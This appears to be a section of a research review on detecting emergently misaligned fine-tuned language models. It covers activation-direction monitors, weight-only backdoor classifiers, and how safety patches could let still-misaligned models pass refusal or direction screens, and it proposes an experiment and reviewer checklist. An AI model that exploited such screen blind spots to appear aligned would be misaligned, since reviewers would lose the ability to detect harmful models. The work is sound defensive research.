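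As the previous section described, the feature can become more active before a model fails the standard tests. A rise can therefore warn reviewers of misalignment, but doesn't prove it by itself.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) recommends a simple version of the activation screen for checking third-party models. Four small models trained on insecure code each had a direction that separated their activations from the original model's with 99.6% accuracy, or 229 of the 230 activations from 115 prompts and two models.

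This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Syed tested each direction on the same activations used to compute it, so any consistent shift from fine-tuning could have scored well. A control model trained on secure code should rule that out, and its accuracy was 50.0% with an effect size of zero. But those are the values one would get if the control adapter hadn't changed the activations at all, which would be surprising for a real fine-tune, so the control needs repeating. The behaviour Syed measured, unwanted code in answers, is also only loosely related to broad misalignment.

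Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They used seven directions instead of one: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, they contrasted the original model's activations under system prompts that embodied the trait with those under prompts that contradicted it. They then ran 115 neutral prompts through each training checkpoint and measured how far it had moved along each direction. For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they fitted a regression to predict the misalignment rate from those seven measurements.

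They fitted the regressions on four datasets and tested them on three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to the usual open-ended questions were misaligned. The table compares their monitor with alternatives on 468 held-out checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

| What the screen measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
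| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality | 36.9% | not compared here |
| Overall size of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The monitor can also distinguish harmful from harmless training in the same field. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The safe answers moved Llama's activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but the monitor missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

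When few uploads are misaligned, many of the monitor's flags could be false. Suppose a reviewer screens 1,000 derivatives, 20 of them misaligned. At the rates in the table, the monitor would catch about 19.6 of the 20 and also flag about 19.6 of the 980 aligned models, so half of its flags would be false. That may be too pessimistic, because all five false alarms in the experiment came from training runs that became dangerous later. It's still a reason to follow a flag with a behavioural test instead of rejecting the model.

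### Why those rates may not hold after a patch

Nghiem and colleagues did not test patched models, and their other tests suggest that the monitor needs recalibrating when conditions change:

- When they switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning, the monitor missed more than 21% of dangerous checkpoints.
- The regression calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen2.5-14B. After recalibration on that model, it missed 16.4%.
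- When training started from an already misaligned model, a monitor calibrated on a clean one failed, and recalibration did not bring back comparable reliability.

The last result matters when a model has been fine-tuned from another fine-tuned model. If the parent was already misaligned and the further fine-tuning was slight, the two models' activations may hardly differ. A reviewer should therefore compare the upload with the original published model, if it can be identified.

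A patch could also change the monitor's inputs directly. The harmlessness direction came from contrasting system prompts that described a safe, responsible AI and an AI with no safety constraints. A patch that restores refusals might well move a model along that direction. In the calibration data, falling harmlessness was one of the main components of the shift that fine-tuning caused. If a patch reversed that fall without repairing the persona, the predicted misalignment rate could drop too far. The other six directions might still reveal the problem, but this is a guess until someone runs the monitor on patched models.

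### Several directions and shared components

A screen built on one direction works best if all misaligned models move the same way. There is some evidence that models trained on bad advice do. Nadaf compared the activation shifts of three released Qwen2.5-14B models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. The shifts had a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

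In a 2025 draft on the forum LessWrong, Hunter reported a different pattern in six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions fell into three groups: two medical models, a financial and a sports model, and two models trained on profane or malicious answers. The average medical direction was 100.2 degrees from the average profane and malicious direction (a cosine of about −0.18). A screen built on the medical direction would therefore give a small negative score to a model that had moved along the profane and malicious direction.

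The draft is inconsistent, since its introduction also describes a dominant component shared by all the directions. In its steering results, vectors from the profane and malicious models were 57% to 64% effective on the advice models, while vectors from the advice models were only 12% to 15% effective on the profane and malicious models. Directions nearly at right angles can evidently still affect the same behaviour. But the warning against using a single direction agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that medical advice and insecure code produced unrelated directions in Olmo.

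Different features can also control different kinds of misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues made the toxic-persona feature more active, GPT-4o recommended more illegal actions but did not make more factual errors. A feature related to sarcasm did increase factual errors. A model patched to suppress only the toxic persona could therefore pass a screen for it and still give false answers.

A screen might instead inspect the parts of the network that misaligned models have in common. One candidate is the set of three attention heads that *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* found to be important in all three of its misaligned models. These heads seem to play a similar role in each model. When the researchers moved the heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another, the transplanted outputs had, on average, 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads on its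 preference between fixed misaligned and aligned answers.

The same study did not test a screen, but its results show how such a screen could fail. With its top five heads returned to normal, the medical model still gave misaligned answers 22.9% of the time, even though a reviewer who inspected only those heads would have found nothing wrong.

### Screens that read only the weights

A repository could run a weights-only screen on every upload without generating any text. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarises each adapter with 20 numbers that describe how its update spreads across directions in the attention layers. A simple classifier used those numbers to detect backdoors, meaning bad behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off, with 100% accuracy on unseen adapters for three model families. Emergent misalignment is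 a different problem, and its training data may leave different traces in the weights.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the main directions of the difference between the tuned and original weights, then flags inputs whose activations align unusually strongly with those directions. In a patched model, the weight difference includes the patch. A large safety vector could therefore supply many of the main directions and keep the method from monitoring those from the harmful training.

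Paul's results are a warning about edits made by arithmetic. A classifier trained to tell ordinary adapters from adapters trained on reversed preferences separated the two groups perfectly on a small test set. Paul then applied it to adapters built without training, by writing activation directions into the weights. The classifier rated all of them healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences.

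Safety vectors are also arithmetic edits, so a classifier trained only on unpatched models could misjudge patched ones in the same way. But the adapters built by arithmetic were the ones that produced gibberish, so their weights may have been unusual for reasons that don't apply to a working patch. A patched derivative also retains an update from ordinary training.

Nadaf's results raise a more basic problem, which is that a misaligned model's weights may barely point in a suspicious direction. The suspicious direction here is the one in weight space that most quickly makes the original model prefer misaligned answers. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192 with this direction, and the first step on harmless chat had a slightly higher cosine of 0.0233. The full updates of three misaligned models lined up with it only one-fifth to one-seventh as closely as the insecure-code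 step did. A screen that used this direction would therefore have rated one step of harmless chat training as more suspicious than all three misaligned models. The comparison is rough, because it compares single steps with whole training runs, and training on code with training on advice.

Nadaf also came closest to producing a false pass on a weight screen. The model described earlier, whose training could not write along the persona directions, became as misaligned as usual. Its update should have had almost no component along those directions, so a screen for that component would presumably have passed the model. In the opposite experiment, a model that could write only along those directions gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. The directions can therefore contribute to misalignment but are not necessary for it. Neither model had a safety patch, and Nadaf did not run a screen.

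### An experiment to measure false passes

No published study appears to have measured how often patched, emergently misaligned derivatives pass a refusal or direction screen, though the components for such a study already exist.

A test of the screens could start with three open-weight models from different families, each fine-tuned separately on harmful answers in four fields, including code and medicine. Five training runs for each pairing of model and field would give 60 fine-tuned models. Another 60, trained on good answers to the same questions, would show how often the screens flag harmless fine-tuned models.

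The researchers would then apply each of these patches separately to every model: RESTA, Safe LoRA, TRACE and the addition of a broad safety vector. As controls, they would also test adding a random vector of the same length as the safety vector and uniformly shrinking the update. They should set each patch's strength as a developer would, by choosing the weakest setting that restores the original refusal rate. They should use different harmful requests for this than for the refusal screen, and they shouldn't tune any patch against the direction screens, because the aim is to measure accidental false passes.

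The screens would be a set of harmful requests, a projection onto one misalignment direction, the seven-direction monitor and a classifier that uses only the model's weights. Their thresholds would come from separate, unpatched models and stay fixed. A second version of each direction screen, calibrated on some patched models, would show whether recalibration helps.

The researchers have to decide which models are really misaligned from their behaviour. They could ask the eight standard questions with and without cues from the training data, and add tests of deception and bias that do not reward refusals. A model would count as misaligned if it did clearly worse on any of these than models trained on good answers and given the same patch. The judges should not know which model wrote an answer.

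The main result would be the share of still-misaligned patched models that pass each screen. This share needs to be compared with the same models' pass rate before patching, because some misaligned models pass refusal screens without a patch. If 40% passed before patching and 90% passed afterwards, the patch would account for an increase of 50 percentage points.

With 60 models, the study could detect a common problem but not rule out a rare one. If all 60 were still misaligned after a patch and none passed the screens, the true rate at which misaligned models pass could still be as high as about 5%. If the patch cured half of them, leaving 30 misaligned models, that limit would be about 10%. Models trained on the same data also resemble each other, so these limits are too low.

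### Checks for people who review uploads

Until someone runs that experiment, a reviewer shouldn't treat passing either kind of screen as evidence that a patched model is aligned. The table lists checks that measure different things and roughly how much work each takes for one derivative.

| Check | Approximate work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal screen | 330 answers to judge | Measures what the patch was designed to change |
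| Seven-direction monitor | 115 prompts, with no answers to generate | Needs access to activations and calibration for each original model |
| Eight broad questions | 800 answers to judge | Can miss rare or conditional misalignment |
| The same questions with a cue | 800 more answers for each cue | The reviewer has to guess the cue |
| The four EMERGE behaviours not defined by refusal | About 16,000 answers to judge | Expensive, and judges are unreliable on deception |
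| The same tests on the unpatched model | Doubles the work | The uploader has to provide it |

The broad questions are the best first addition to a refusal screen because they test for emergent misalignment directly. A patched model can't do well on them just by declining harmful requests. A reviewer should also read some of the answers, since a model that refuses harmless questions might avoid misaligned answers without being useful.

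Reviewers can start with the model's description when writing cued prompts. If it mentions medical training, they can set the broad questions in a hospital, and if it mentions code, they can ask for answers in a code template. They should also give the original model the same prompts, because some cues produce bad answers without any harmful training. If the description is vague or wrong, a clean result is only weak evidence that the model is not misaligned.

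A reviewer who can't run the full EMERGE tests could ask each question once instead of ten times, which reduces the total to about 1,600 answers. That should be enough to notice a large rise in bias or deception across many questions. The reviewer would also need to test the original model, since some models were already very deceptive before fine-tuning.

The seven-direction monitor takes little work to run on each upload but a lot to set up. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it with 12 training runs and 156 tested checkpoints per model. That effort could be worthwhile for a popular model with thousands of derivatives. The calibration set should include both aligned and misaligned patched models, and the reviewer should still test a sample of the models that pass.

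Repositories could also ask uploaders to declare any patch and supply the adapter from before the patch was applied. A reviewer could then run the direction screen on the unpatched update and compare both versions' answers to the broad questions. If the unpatched version is misaligned, the patched one needs the cued and non-refusal tests even if its standard answers look normal. Without the earlier adapter, the reviewer can still compute the total change from the original model, but usually can't tell which part came from the patch.
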